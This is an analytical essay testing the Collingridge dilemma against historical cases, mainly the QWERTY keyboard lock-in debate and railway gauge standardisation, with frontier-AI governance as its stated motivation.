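# Testing the Collingridge dilemma against the historical record, and what it implies for the timing of action on frontier AI

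## The Collingridge dilemma and how to test it

The Collingridge dilemma is the claim that people can easily change a technology while it is new but do not yet know what harm it will do, and that by the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. By then, firms have invested in the technology and users have formed habits around it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set out the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Writers on nanotechnology, the life sciences and artificial intelligence have since relied on it.

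In debates over frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), people usually cite the dilemma as a reason to act early. The strength of that reason depends on whether technologies behave as Collingridge described, which is largely a historical question. Seven technologies with well-documented histories bear on it: the QWERTY keyboard, railway gauges, the light-water nuclear reactor, leaded petrol, CFCs (gases that deplete the ozone layer), recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) and third-party cookies (small files that let advertisers track people across websites).

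### What Collingridge claimed

According to Collingridge, avoiding a technology's harmful effects requires that somebody know the effects exist or will come, and that somebody be able to change the technology to avoid them. He argued that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify stepping in, but later "control has become costly and slow".

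Collingridge illustrated the dilemma with the motor car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could have altered the car's design and use without much trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in the fuel or the drain on a non-renewable resource. Decades later everyone could see these effects, but the car had become very hard to change. But refiners did not add lead to petrol until the 1920s, so the lead hazard came from a later choice, and anyone testing the dilemma has to say which choice they are dating.

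The dilemma has two halves. The information problem is that people cannot know the harms well enough while the technology is still easy to change. The power problem is that once they do know, investments, habits and interests make change slow and expensive. Collingridge called these the "prediction horn" and the "control horn", and *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) makes the same distinction between an early knowledge problem and a late power problem. Either problem can occur without the other. People may see a harm coming and find nobody able or willing to act, or they may discover it late and fix it within a year.

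Collingridge wrote that control is difficult, "and not rarely impossible". This describes a tendency, so one technology that escaped the dilemma would not refute him. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, holds that the experience of recent decades refutes only the most extreme version of the claim. A historical test should therefore measure how often each half of the dilemma holds, and for what kinds of technology.

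### A problem he thought manageable

Collingridge stated the dilemma near the start of his book and spent much of the rest on ways out of it. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, reviewed how the literature on responsible innovation uses his work and found many citations of the dilemma but little engagement with the arguments around it.

Recent writing on AI often uses the dilemma to argue for acting early, but that conclusion does not follow from the dilemma alone. If the information problem is real, people who act early know little about the technology's effects and may well fix the wrong thing. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which measures how well countries have prepared for the possibility of sentient AI, concludes from the dilemma that the time to build governance is now. *The Moral Check* (2026) uses it to argue for governing AI "ex ante".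 *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) is more careful, noting that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable.

Collingridge instead gave up on better forecasting and worked on the power problem. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that nobody can conclusively justify a decision and that people make progress by finding their errors. On this view, people make choices about a new technology under ignorance, meaning that they cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. Since they are certain to make mistakes but cannot know which ones, he argued that they should choose technologies they will be able to change.

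Collingridge's central idea is the corrigible decision. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only minor harm that they can undo quickly and at little expense. (AI safety researchers use "corrigible" differently, to describe an AI system that accepts correction.) Discovering mistakes depends on monitoring, by which Collingridge meant continued scrutiny of a decision's real consequences to find errors. Undoing the harm depends on the control cost, his term for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Where nobody can know the control cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since their owners lose less by abandoning them.

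Collingridge treated three pieces of advice as equivalent: make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open. He acknowledged that all of them cost money. A country that relies on many small power stations can change course more easily than one that relies on a few huge ones, but it gives up economies of scale. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) applies the idea to institutions that depend on AI. In its example, a hospital's oversight committee has the authority to suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to run the service without it. The committee can spot the error and order the remedy, but the control cost is still prohibitive.

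Technologies become harder to control over time because they become entrenched. People build other things around them, so changing the technology means changing those things too. *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* (2019) reads Collingridge as holding that entrenchment also gives defenders of the status quo an unfair advantage in debate. He named other obstacles too. Competition can narrow the options until rivals are all racing to perfect the same design, and experts who work for the organisations behind a technology tend to be too optimistic about it and to shield it from criticism.

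Collingridge called another trap the hedging circle and used electricity as his example. Planners who fear a shortage make high forecasts of demand and build large power stations to match. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks right. Because the planners count only a shortfall as an error, energy saving and small-scale supply always look like the riskier choice.

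Collingridge also proposed four marks for recognising an inflexible technology in advance: a long lead time, large unit size, high capital intensity and dependence on special infrastructure. Each makes mistakes slower or more expensive to correct. A long lead time delays their discovery. When units are large, few are built, so there are few trials to learn from and each failure is big. Capital intensity raises the loss from scrapping the technology, and special infrastructure has to change along with it or go to waste. He found these marks in system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle, all of them large, expensive projects. A keyboard layout or a browser cookie has hardly any of the four marks, so if those also proved hard to change, size and expense cannot fully explain inflexibility.

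Critics have found real gaps in this programme. Croy's main objection is that Collingridge cannot do without the prediction he rejects. To pick the more corrigible of two designs, a developer needs some idea of what monitoring and correction will cost, and nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring a pollution problem they had not imagined. The developer must also decide how corrigible the design should be, which depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Collingridge's answer, in *Critical Decision Making* (1982), was that one can judge a system's flexibility without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. That seems right for coarse comparisons (a dam is plainly harder to undo than a pump) but much less convincing for fine ones, where flexibility is expensive and whether it is worth the expense depends on the size of the danger. Croy would settle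 for the weaker rule of always including some corrigible options among the alternatives under development.

Another worry is urgency. Genus and Stirling point out that small, reversible steps are poorly suited to a problem such as climate change, which seems to call for fast, large-scale change. Croy notes that when time is short, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible path can be more reasonable.

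### Three assumptions under the dilemma

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) identifies assumptions about time, knowledge and power behind the dilemma. Stating each assumption separately makes it easier to say what evidence would refute it.

The dilemma assumes that a technology starts out easy to change and only gets harder to change over time. Liebert and Schmidt object that this relies on an outdated picture of innovation as a straight chain from research to market, and that Collingridge never clearly defines "early" and "late". The assumption would be false for any technology whose design was hard to change from the start, or became hard to change and later became easy to change again.

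The dilemma's assumption about knowledge is that nobody can foresee the harm during the soft stage. A specific, credible warning from that period would falsify it. Schmidt (2022), in *Technology and the future*, gives a reason to expect such warnings, which is that many new technologies build on or combine older ones, so people already know a good deal about the risks. Croy similarly argues that the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Both arguments suggest that people have partial knowledge of most technologies' consequences, which would weaken the dilemma.

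The assumption about power is that some outside controller, typically a government, can steer the technology early and loses that ability later. Evidence against it would include a late change that was cheap or fast, or an early stage when no such controller existed and so there was no power to lose. Liebert and Schmidt add that researchers and other participants shape a technology from the inside, which matters when the people who warned about a technology were also developing it.

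### Path dependence and lock-in

Economists have studied the hardening of technologies as path dependence, in which an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) traced it to three conditions, which the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* also applies to railways: the parts of the system have to fit one another, each user gains when others use the same technique, and investments are hard to undo. These conditions may produce lock-in, a path-dependent outcome that no single user or firm gains by leaving, even if all might gain by leaving together. Users stay with the existing design if the switching cost, which is the total cost of moving, including retraining and coordination with others, exceeds the present value of the gain from a new design. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path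 Dependence* describes staying in this case as a Nash equilibrium (nobody does better by moving alone) that is not Pareto-efficient (some other outcome would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off).

David himself distinguishes path dependence from lock-in to an inefficient outcome in *Path dependence* (2007), so evidence that history mattered does not show that it produced a bad result. An inferior outcome is a remediable inefficiency only if some feasible action could have avoided it, or could still correct it, for less than the benefit. If switching everyone to a better design would cost more than they would gain, keeping the old one is sensible. W. Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies made lock-in a standard idea in economics, but critics reply that few of the famous cases pass this stricter test.

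Lock-in is narrower than entrenchment. A technology is locked in when each user would lose by being the only one to abandon it. A technology can also be entrenched for a single owner, who may have a half-built plant or a licence that took ten years to obtain. Users may be able to escape lock-in by coordinating, but coordination does not help an owner with a sunk investment.

### Five dates

The vagueness about "early" and "late" is the main obstacle to testing the dilemma, and the cure is to put dates on each history:

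1. The design choice: when the makers, or a body that sets standards, settled on the feature that later caused the trouble.
2. The warning date: when someone first made a credible public or expert statement of the harm or defect.
3. The alternative: when a workable substitute became available.
4. The closing date: roughly when the intervention window ended, that window being the period in which people could change the design without coordinated or compelled switching by many parties.
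5. The reversal, if there was one: when it came, how long it took and what it cost.

A warning that came before the closing date is evidence against the information problem, and a late change that was cheap or fast is evidence against the power problem. A technology shows the full dilemma only if the warning came after the closing date and correction was then slow and costly or never happened.

The mixed results may be more instructive. Where the warning came in time but change was still slow and expensive later, somebody knew about the problem and nobody with the power to act did so. Better forecasting would not have helped much in these cases, because the fault lay with incentives, authority or attention. Where the warning came late but correction was easy, ignorance did limited damage, which is the situation Collingridge hoped to bring about by design. The date when an alternative became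 available also matters, because if people kept a harmful design for twenty years when nothing else worked, the delay is weak evidence of entrenchment.

Several of these dates require judgement. The closing date is the easiest to get wrong, because researchers may be tempted to infer it from the fact that nobody changed course, which would make the power problem true by definition. The evidence for the closing date should be independent of the outcome: the number of units in use, the money already sunk, and the other products that depended on the design.

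It is easy to give early warnings too much weight, because with hindsight one can find a warning about almost anything, and contemporaries also heard warnings about harms that never happened. Collingridge's standard was knowledge sufficient to warrant control, so a warning counts more against him if it named the mechanism of harm and rested on evidence that others could check at the time, while a vague premonition barely counts.

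Calling a change "cheap" or "fast" compares it with something that did not happen, either an earlier change or no change. David, replying to critics of path dependence, grants that judging its economic importance involves difficult questions about such counterfactuals. The record includes the cost of conversion or the length of a phase-out for only some technologies. For the others, the best available evidence is whether the change needed a law, a treaty or only a decision by one firm. The seven cases also cannot yield a rate, because historians write about technologies that caused trouble or a famous argument, and the many designs that were quietly corrected in time have left much less of a record.

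## The QWERTY keyboard and the dispute over lock-in

QWERTY, the standard English-language keyboard layout, is named after the first six letters of its top row. Economists have argued about it since 1985, when Paul David presented it as a case of an industry adopting the wrong design and keeping it. Since a keyboard layout has hardly any of Collingridge's four marks of an inflexible technology, any difficulty in changing it must have come mainly from its users.

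### How QWERTY became the standard

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867 and spent the next six years trying to make it work. Each letter sat on the end of a metal bar that swung up to strike the paper from below. If the typist hit two keys in quick succession, the bars could clash and jam. The paper carriage hid the printing point, so the typist discovered a jam only on lifting the carriage. Sholes moved the keys out of alphabetical order to reduce the jams. The gun maker E. Remington and Sons took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics made the last adjustments to the layout.

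The machine sold badly at first. David estimates that there were little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines were appearing, some with no typebars to jam. The Hammond and the Blickensderfer came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held DHIATENSOR, enough to spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer it as an option.

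David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was developed on Remington's keyboard. Typing schools taught QWERTY, so offices bought machines that the available typists could use, and new learners chose the layout they expected to find in most offices. Employers had little reason to pay for training on another layout, because a typist could take the skill to a competitor. As it became cheaper to change a machine's keyboard and harder to change typists' habits, it became more profitable for makers to fit their machines to the typists.

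David compared this process to drawing balls from an urn and, after each draw, returning the ball with another of the same colour. Each draw makes that colour more likely next time. If this feedback is strong enough, one colour's share will eventually approach 100 per cent. Nobody can predict which colour it will be, and the early draws affect the outcome most.

### Arthur's model and the subsidy reply

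W. Brian Arthur, whose work David drew on, turned this idea into a model of two competing designs. Puffert, an economic historian sympathetic to David, sets out the basic version in his encyclopedia article on path dependence. Half of the payoff table is for people who prefer design A and half is for people who prefer B. Each design becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Once one design leads by more than twenty adoptions, even people who initially preferred the other do better by choosing the leader. Chance decides which design wins, but neither outcome is worse overall.

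Arthur's second version does allow a bad outcome. Here everyone has the same preferences, and B starts out worse than A but improves faster:

| Previous adoptions of the design | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first adopter would get 10 from A and 4 from B, and so chooses A. That raises the payoff from A slightly and leaves B at 4, so the second adopter also chooses A, and so does everyone after that. After ninety adoptions, the payoff from A is 19, whereas the payoff from B would have been 31 if the same ninety people had chosen it. B gives a higher total payoff for any group of more than 61 people, but no individual adopter ever has a reason to choose it.

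Arthur assumed that people consider only the payoff available when they choose and that nobody owns either design. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged both assumptions. In *An Overview of Path Dependence* (Margolis and Liebowitz, 1997), they argue that if somebody owns B, the owner can cut the price for early users and make the money back later.

The table gives the cost of doing so. Suppose n people have already adopted B and nobody has adopted A. The next person gets 10 from A and 4 + 0.3n from B, so the owner of B must offer a subsidy of 6 − 0.3n. The first adopter needs 6 and the second needs 5.7. After twenty adopters, the owner has paid out 63 units and B needs no further subsidy. If the owner could then charge each new adopter the full amount by which B is worth more than A, it would recover the 63 units by the forty-first adopter.

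Margolis and Liebowitz add that buyers have foresight too. They interpret the payoffs as benefits to every user that grow as others join. On that reading, an early adopter who expects a hundred people to follow will choose B without a subsidy. If nobody owns the design, prospective users can agree among themselves to adopt it.

This reply is good, but it depends on timing and knowledge. If thirty people have already adopted A, it is worth 13 to the next person, the gap becomes 9 − 0.3n, and the owner of B has to spend 139.5 units on subsidies over thirty adopters. After ninety adoptions of A, the total subsidy needed is 382.5. It grows with delay, as the power problem would lead one to expect. The owner also has to know that B will improve faster than A, at a stage when B looks much worse. Puffert points out that A may win because buyers and suppliers wrongly expect it to stay ahead, and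 in that case nobody offers the subsidy.

### Three degrees of path dependence

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis sort cases of path dependence by whether anybody could have done better. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Their example is someone who parts their hair on the left on a whim and keeps doing so for life.

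In second-degree path dependence, a choice proves worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known that when they made it, and it is now hard to change. In third-degree path dependence, people could have recognised a better, feasible option, either at the time or later, but did not take it. Critics of the QWERTY story demand evidence of this third kind, which is a remediable inefficiency.

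Liebowitz and Margolis regard only the third degree as a market failure, because the term implies that some feasible arrangement would have produced a better result. In the first degree, nothing is lost. In the second, a government with the same information would have had no better grounds for choosing, and the benefit of reversing the choice now would not justify the expense. They include in that expense the work of organising a switch, such as finding out what thousands of users want and getting them to move together.

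Second-degree path dependence closely resembles the Collingridge dilemma. Margolis and Liebowitz accept that it is very common, but they object when economists conclude from such cases that markets make avoidable mistakes. Collingridge's argument doesn't depend on that conclusion, because a choice that was reasonable when it was made can still lead to an outcome that people regret and can't easily change.

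### How much worse is QWERTY?

David did at times write as if QWERTY belonged in the third degree. He said that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His main evidence was the Dvorak Simplified Keyboard, which August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as showing that the gain in efficiency would repay the cost of retraining a typist within ten days of full-time work. If that were true, almost every large office in the world was wasting money by keeping QWERTY.

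The story spread well beyond economics, and Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) complained that it appeared in newspapers, popular books and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Liebowitz and Margolis had already re-examined the typing trials in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and concluded that QWERTY is "about as good a design as any alternative". They found that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak himself had supervised the Navy study, which they later called "transparently rigged". The study compared the Dvorak typists' speeds on their first and last days, but it used averages over the first four and last four days for the QWERTY typists, which made the QWERTY typists' improvement look smaller.

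A later trial had the opposite result. In the 1950s the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, asked Earle Strong to find out whether federal typists should switch to Dvorak. According to the encyclopedia article *Dvorak keyboard layout*, Strong first retrained a group of QWERTY typists on Dvorak until they regained their old speed, which took about 100 hours. He then gave them further training alongside a matched group who practised on QWERTY. The Dvorak typists gained no speed advantage, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that they were less accurate.

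Strong's study had only 20 typists, a small sample for detecting a difference of a few per cent. Supporters of Dvorak also reject the study and, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out awkward facts about Strong.

The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at between 2 and 6 per cent. Puffert prefers the estimate of Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, who judged from several studies that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than Dvorak and other alternatives. Both estimates are far below the 20 to 40 per cent that Apple advertised in the 1980s.

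Someone who types for 2,000 hours a year and becomes 5 per cent faster saves roughly 95 hours a year. If retraining takes 100 hours, the typist recovers that time in a little over a year, or somewhat longer if it takes more practice to exceed the old speed. Someone who types for an hour each working day saves only about 12 hours a year and needs more than eight years to recover the time. So switching might make sense for full-time typists if the ergonomic estimates are right, but for hardly anyone else. And full-time typists mostly worked for employers, who would lose their investment in retraining when a typist left.

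In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) replied to the critics without defending the Navy figures. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not yet found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David called this test circular because it assumes that somebody would already have made money by correcting any market failure.

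He is right that employers' behaviour cannot prove QWERTY to be the best layout, but McCloskey's question has some force. A company that size buys its own machines and can retrain its staff together, so it does not have to wait for other firms to switch. If the gain really repaid the cost in ten days, even high staff turnover would not have stopped the company from switching.

David also put the burden of proof on anyone who says the market produced a good result, since economic theory gives no reason to expect the best design to win when users gain from making the same choice as others. He thought the argument over efficiency missed his point that history can determine which outcome occurs even when neither is better. He objected to judging the layout by modern keyboards alone, because any disadvantage of a poor layout also affected people using manual typewriters decades ago.

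Puffert accepts that the cost of switching appears to outweigh the benefit, so staying with QWERTY is no market failure. But he finds that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how QWERTY won. They argued that typewriter sellers could have trained typists on other layouts, without showing that sellers did so while touch typing was spreading. David's evidence on the role of the schools is also inconclusive, but his account gives the only detailed mechanism that either side has offered for those years.

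### Whether the layout was an accident

Neil Kay, whose work Galbraith and Kay extend, credits QWERTY with sounder engineering than the popular story does. The typebars on Sholes's machine hung in a ring, and jams tended to occur between neighbouring bars. With 26 letters and 44 typebars, some letters had to be neighbours. Kay argues that Sholes followed an "infrequency principle" and placed two letters side by side only if they seldom follow one another in English, such as Q and A or F and V.

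Kay tested this on Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words from Sholes's time. He counted how often a word contained two consecutive letters with neighbouring typebars. This happened 146 times with QWERTY, or about once every thousand words. It would have happened 2,358 times with the Dvorak layout on the same machine, about sixteen times as often, and even more often with an alphabetical layout.

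This is good evidence that QWERTY suited the machine it was made for. It cannot show which layout is faster on a machine without typebars, and Dvorak was designing for typewriters sixty years newer. Galbraith and Kay go further and deny that QWERTY is a case of path dependence. But David used "accident" of history to mean a choice that people made for reasons unconnected with the question that later mattered. Sholes's effort to keep certain typebars apart fits that definition, even if it was clever.

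Their stronger point is that anyone with a computer can now rearrange the letter keys in software, but hardly anyone does. A person who switches doesn't have to wait for others to do the same, though using someone else's keyboard becomes a nuisance. Most users therefore stay with QWERTY mainly because retraining would take effort and bring only a small gain. Lock-in, where each person stays because the others do, describes the offices and typing schools of the 1890s much better than it describes laptop users today.

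### Escaping an inferior platform

Which design was better is often disputed in historical cases, so Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan studied lock-in in the laboratory, where they could determine which platform was better. Their 80 participants played in groups of four, with two players of each of two types, like buyers and sellers. In each period, every player chose one of two platforms. Players gained from having the other type on their platform and lost from competing with their own type. A run lasted fifteen periods, and only one platform was open for the first five.

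In one version of the experiment in *Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014), a player earned 9 points a period, after an access fee, if all four players met on the better platform and 7 if all four met on the worse one. A player who left the worse platform while the others stayed would have earned 1. This situation is lock-in as economists define it, and in theory a group could stay on the worse platform indefinitely.

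Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes Hossain and Morgan's finding that in sixty runs their subjects never got stuck on the inferior platform, even when it had a head start. When the better platform arrived second and charged a higher fee, it reached 90 per cent of the market in four periods, according to HKUST (2010), Hossain's university in Hong Kong. *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) also found that groups converged on the more efficient platform in games where the two could in theory have coexisted.

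Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment with 48 Norwegian students and got the same result. With another 60 students, they changed only the payoff for being the only player of one's type on the worse platform with both players of the other type, like a lone seller with two buyers. They raised it from 13 to 24. Standard theory predicts no effect, because the other seller would want to join and the position could not last. But coordination collapsed. The better platform started with more than half of the players, but its share stayed below 30 per cent in the last of three runs.

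They also found that a head start for the worse platform made a player less likely to choose the better one, by 9 percentage points with the original payoffs and 11 with the altered ones. But members of the groups that failed to coordinate kept switching between the platforms rather than settling on the worse one.

These experiments are decent evidence that small groups can escape a bad platform when everyone can see the payoffs and moving is easy. They are much weaker evidence about typewriters, because the players chose afresh every period and had nothing to unlearn, whereas David's account depends on typists who had spent months acquiring a skill. *The Qwerty Phenomenon* makes the related objection that earlier studies rejected the QWERTY effect because they left out people's bias towards whatever they already use.

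In the market for video recorders, an early lead did not last. Sony's Betamax had a head start of about two years but lost to VHS. Margolis and Liebowitz dispute the popular account that Betamax was the better format. Product tests at the time found no clear difference in picture quality, and the larger VHS cassette held more tape. When the American company RCA was choosing a format, Betamax could record for two hours at reduced quality and VHS for four, long enough for a football game. Home users chose VHS. Puffert accepts that Betamax was not superior for home use but still finds path dependence. Suppliers backed VHS partly because they saw others backing it, and video rental shops later stocked more films for the leading format, which drove Betamax out of the market. A lead could be reversed while few people owned recorders, but it became decisive once a rental market had grown around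 one format.

### Dating the QWERTY case

Sholes and Remington settled the layout in 1872 and 1873, and rival keyboards were on sale during the typewriter boom that began in the 1880s. The warning is harder to date. Nobody seems to have measured QWERTY's disadvantage until Dvorak's time, and his measurements were unreliable. Galbraith and Kay do mention published objections from 1893. These objections count as a weak warning that arrived just before the window closed.

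David argues that the window for changing layouts closed in the mid-1890s. The figure of 5,000 machines in 1880 is good evidence that it was still wide open then. His evidence for 1895 is weaker, because he relies mainly on manufacturers converging on QWERTY, which is the outcome he wants to explain. A count of trained typists by layout would be a better test.

QWERTY was never replaced, though the US government twice considered switching to Dvorak. After the 1944 study, the Navy ordered several thousand Dvorak typewriters, but the Treasury blocked the order. Strong's typing trial ended the second attempt in 1956.

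On these dates QWERTY is a poor example of the information problem. Buyers could see other layouts on sale before the industry standardised, but they lacked a reliable measurement of a small difference, which a few careful typing trials could have supplied. QWERTY is also weaker evidence for the power problem than its fame suggests, because nobody has shown that it is a remediable inefficiency. Its survival for more than a century would be strong evidence if switching had clearly been worthwhile, but with a gain of between 2 and 10 per cent and 100 hours of retraining, most people have had good reason to stay.

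The case does establish that a design with an early lead of a few thousand machines can long outlive the engineering problem it solved. It also exposes a gap in Collingridge's four marks of inflexibility, which describe equipment, whereas the investment that held QWERTY in place was in typists' training. A hundred hours of retraining is modest for one person, but every trained user would have to do it, and a manufacturer cannot remove that need by redesigning the machine.

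## Railway gauges and late conversion

Track gauge is the distance between the inner faces of a railway's two rails, and more than half of the world's railway routes use 4 feet 8.5 inches. North American railways converted more than 30,000 miles of track between 1870 and 1890, even though gauge should be much harder to change than a keyboard layout. A railway that changes its gauge alone can no longer exchange trains with its neighbours, while a typist can learn another keyboard without anyone's help.

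### How a colliery gauge spread

The English engineer George Stephenson ran his early steam locomotives near Newcastle, on mining tramways with a gauge of 4 feet 8 inches. He kept that gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, but added half an inch to give the wheels more room. His son Robert later told a parliamentary commission that his father had "adopted" the gauge rather than proposed it (Puffert 2001, *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*). Stephenson's rivals for the contract had planned a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches.

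The Liverpool and Manchester was the first railway designed only for steam, and engineers came from abroad to study it. Belgium, France, Austria and several German and Italian states adopted its gauge in the 1830s, often along with British locomotives or engineers. In Britain, new lines matched the gauge so they could exchange traffic. Some American visitors copied the gauge only roughly. New York's railroad commissioners recommended "about five feet" in 1832, and by then American builders had introduced four gauges within three and a half inches of one another.

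From the mid-1830s, many engineers wanted a wider gauge than Stephenson's. Locomotive builders found it hard to fit more powerful, easily maintained engines between his rails, and civil engineers expected a broad gauge to give more speed, stability and capacity. Better locomotive designs removed much of this advantage in the 1840s and 1850s. Most railway engineers today would still choose a somewhat broader gauge if starting afresh, but they don't think the gain would be large.

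### Nine regions

Having several gauges at once caused the greater loss. By the 1860s North America had nine regions, each with its own prevailing gauge. *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (Puffert, 2000) reports that in 1865 a train from an average starting point could reach 18 per cent of the continent's network without meeting a different gauge.

Some of this variety had trivial causes. The promoters of an early Ohio line reportedly liked the whistle of a locomotive whose original buyer had cancelled the order, so they bought it and built their track to fit, at 4 feet 10 inches. Later lines connected to theirs, and the gauge spread across most of the state. Other companies chose an odd gauge on purpose. The New York and Erie Railroad's promoters chose 6 feet to stop traffic from going to rival cities, but as long-distance trade grew, the gauge did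 more to keep traffic out than to keep it in.

Puffert built a computer model of 256 railway lines on a grid to show how such regions form and why some last. The owner of each new line weighs a preferred gauge against the benefit of matching other lines, and may convert later if the gain exceeds the cost. A line gains 1 unit for each direct neighbour with the same gauge and 0.08 units for each line in the network it joins. Converting costs 10 units.

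One run produced a broad-gauge network of 160 lines and two narrow-gauge networks, of 15 and 81 lines. In the network of 15, a border line with equal numbers of neighbours on each gauge would gain 0.08 × (160 − 14), or about 11.7 units, by converting, so its owner converts. The next line is then on the border, and eventually the whole network converts. A similar line in the network of 81 would gain only 6.4 units and does not convert. Only one line in that network converted, although the other 80 would have produced a net gain by converting together, which makes this lock-in in the strict sense.

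When Puffert reran the simulation with the owners' preferences shifted by one ten-thousandth of their range, one owner chose a different gauge, and as a result the whole grid ended up on the narrow gauge.

### Thirteen thousand miles in two days

Real railways could coordinate in ways that the basic model leaves out. In the mid-1860s two American companies paid much of the cost of laying a third rail across south-western Ontario so that standard-gauge trains could run through. In 1869 the Pennsylvania Railroad leased three lines across Ohio and changed their gauge to match its own. By the early 1880s the South was the main exception to a common gauge, with about 70 per cent of its track at 5 feet.

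At the border of the South, where the gauge changed, steam hoists lifted each wagon so that workers could swap its wheel assemblies. One border railway, the Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific, spent $32,365 on its breaks of gauge in 1884, about three and a half times its net income that year. But as Gross (2019) explains in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, a border railway that converted by itself would only have moved the break to the other end of its line, and an interior railway that converted by itself would have created a second break.

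Most of the major southern railways could already discuss conversion in the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, a cartel they had formed with the coastal steamship companies in 1875 after a series of price wars. Two large lines on the edge of the region, the Illinois Central and the Mobile and Ohio, converted on their own in 1881 and 1885, which put pressure on their competitors. The cartel's members decided in July 1885 to follow, and in February 1886 they fixed the date and the technical details. They chose 4 feet 9 inches, the Pennsylvania Railroad's gauge, which was close enough to the standard gauge for trains to run on both.

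In the following weeks the companies prepared the track and took some of their locomotives and wagons out of service to alter the wheels. Traffic stopped on the evening of 30 May. Over the next 36 hours, workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. By the evening of 1 June trains were running again.

Gross puts the total cost at $1.2 million or more, and Puffert's figure of $150 a mile implies nearly $2 million. Both sums were small compared with the value of the railways, because most of the money in a railway goes into the roadbed, which the companies didn't have to change. The Cincinnati line spent about 1.6 times the direct annual cost of its breaks of gauge, so it could expect to recover the money in under two years.

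Gross measured the change's effect on trade using the cartel's records for 52 routes from northern ports to southern cities. Steamships had always bypassed the breaks of gauge, so they served as a comparison. On the shorter routes, where a fixed delay mattered most, the railways' share of traffic rose from 40 to 56 per cent. On the longest routes it did not change significantly. Total shipments grew no faster on short routes than on long ones, and freight rates hardly changed, apart from a few small increases. The railways seem to have kept most of the gain. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville and Nashville, the South's largest railway, had risen 17 percentage points more than other railway shares would have predicted.

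Gross argues that the cartel helped by giving the companies a place to coordinate and by fixing prices, which let them recover what they spent. In his model, companies that compete on price would have had to pass the savings on to customers, so none would have paid to convert. That result depends on very fierce competition between identical services, and the Ontario and Ohio conversions show that side payments or common ownership could also lead companies to convert. Gross thinks the South might have converted without a cartel, though later or more slowly. Congress outlawed such cartels in 1890, and antitrust law also limits what AI companies may agree with one another.

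### One owner, three governments

Britain's Great Western Railway could set its own gauge without anyone else's agreement. Its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, chose a gauge of 7 feet in 1835 because he expected the company's territory to be self-contained. By 1845 the breaks of gauge where its lines met other railways were a public scandal, and Parliament soon restricted the spread of the 7-foot gauge. The company laid a third rail on its busiest routes so that standard-gauge trains could also use them, and converted to standard gauge in stages from 1868.

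In May 1892, 4,200 men converted the Great Western Railway's last 171 route miles of broad gauge in a weekend, according to *The End of the Great Western Railway's Broad Gauge*, by the Friends of the National Railway Museum. The Broad Gauge Society gives 177 miles and 4,700 men. Three quarters of the passenger carriages were already of a type that workshops could convert quickly. The change cost about £800,000, which may include more than the final weekend's work.

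Only three Australian colonies had to agree on a railway gauge, but they failed to do so. In the early 1850s New South Wales persuaded Victoria and South Australia to adopt 5 feet 3 inches, then hired a new engineer and switched its own plans to 4 feet 8.5 inches. Victoria, which had already ordered equipment, appealed to the British colonial administration, which refused to intervene. The estimated cost of unifying the gauges rose from at most £20,000 in 1853 to £2.4 million in 1897 and £12.1 million in 1913, while the governments argued over how to divide it. A standard-gauge route between the state capitals was not completed until 1982. The rising estimates are the clearest measurement of the power problem in the history of gauge, and much of the delay came from the lack of any authority that could settle the dispute.

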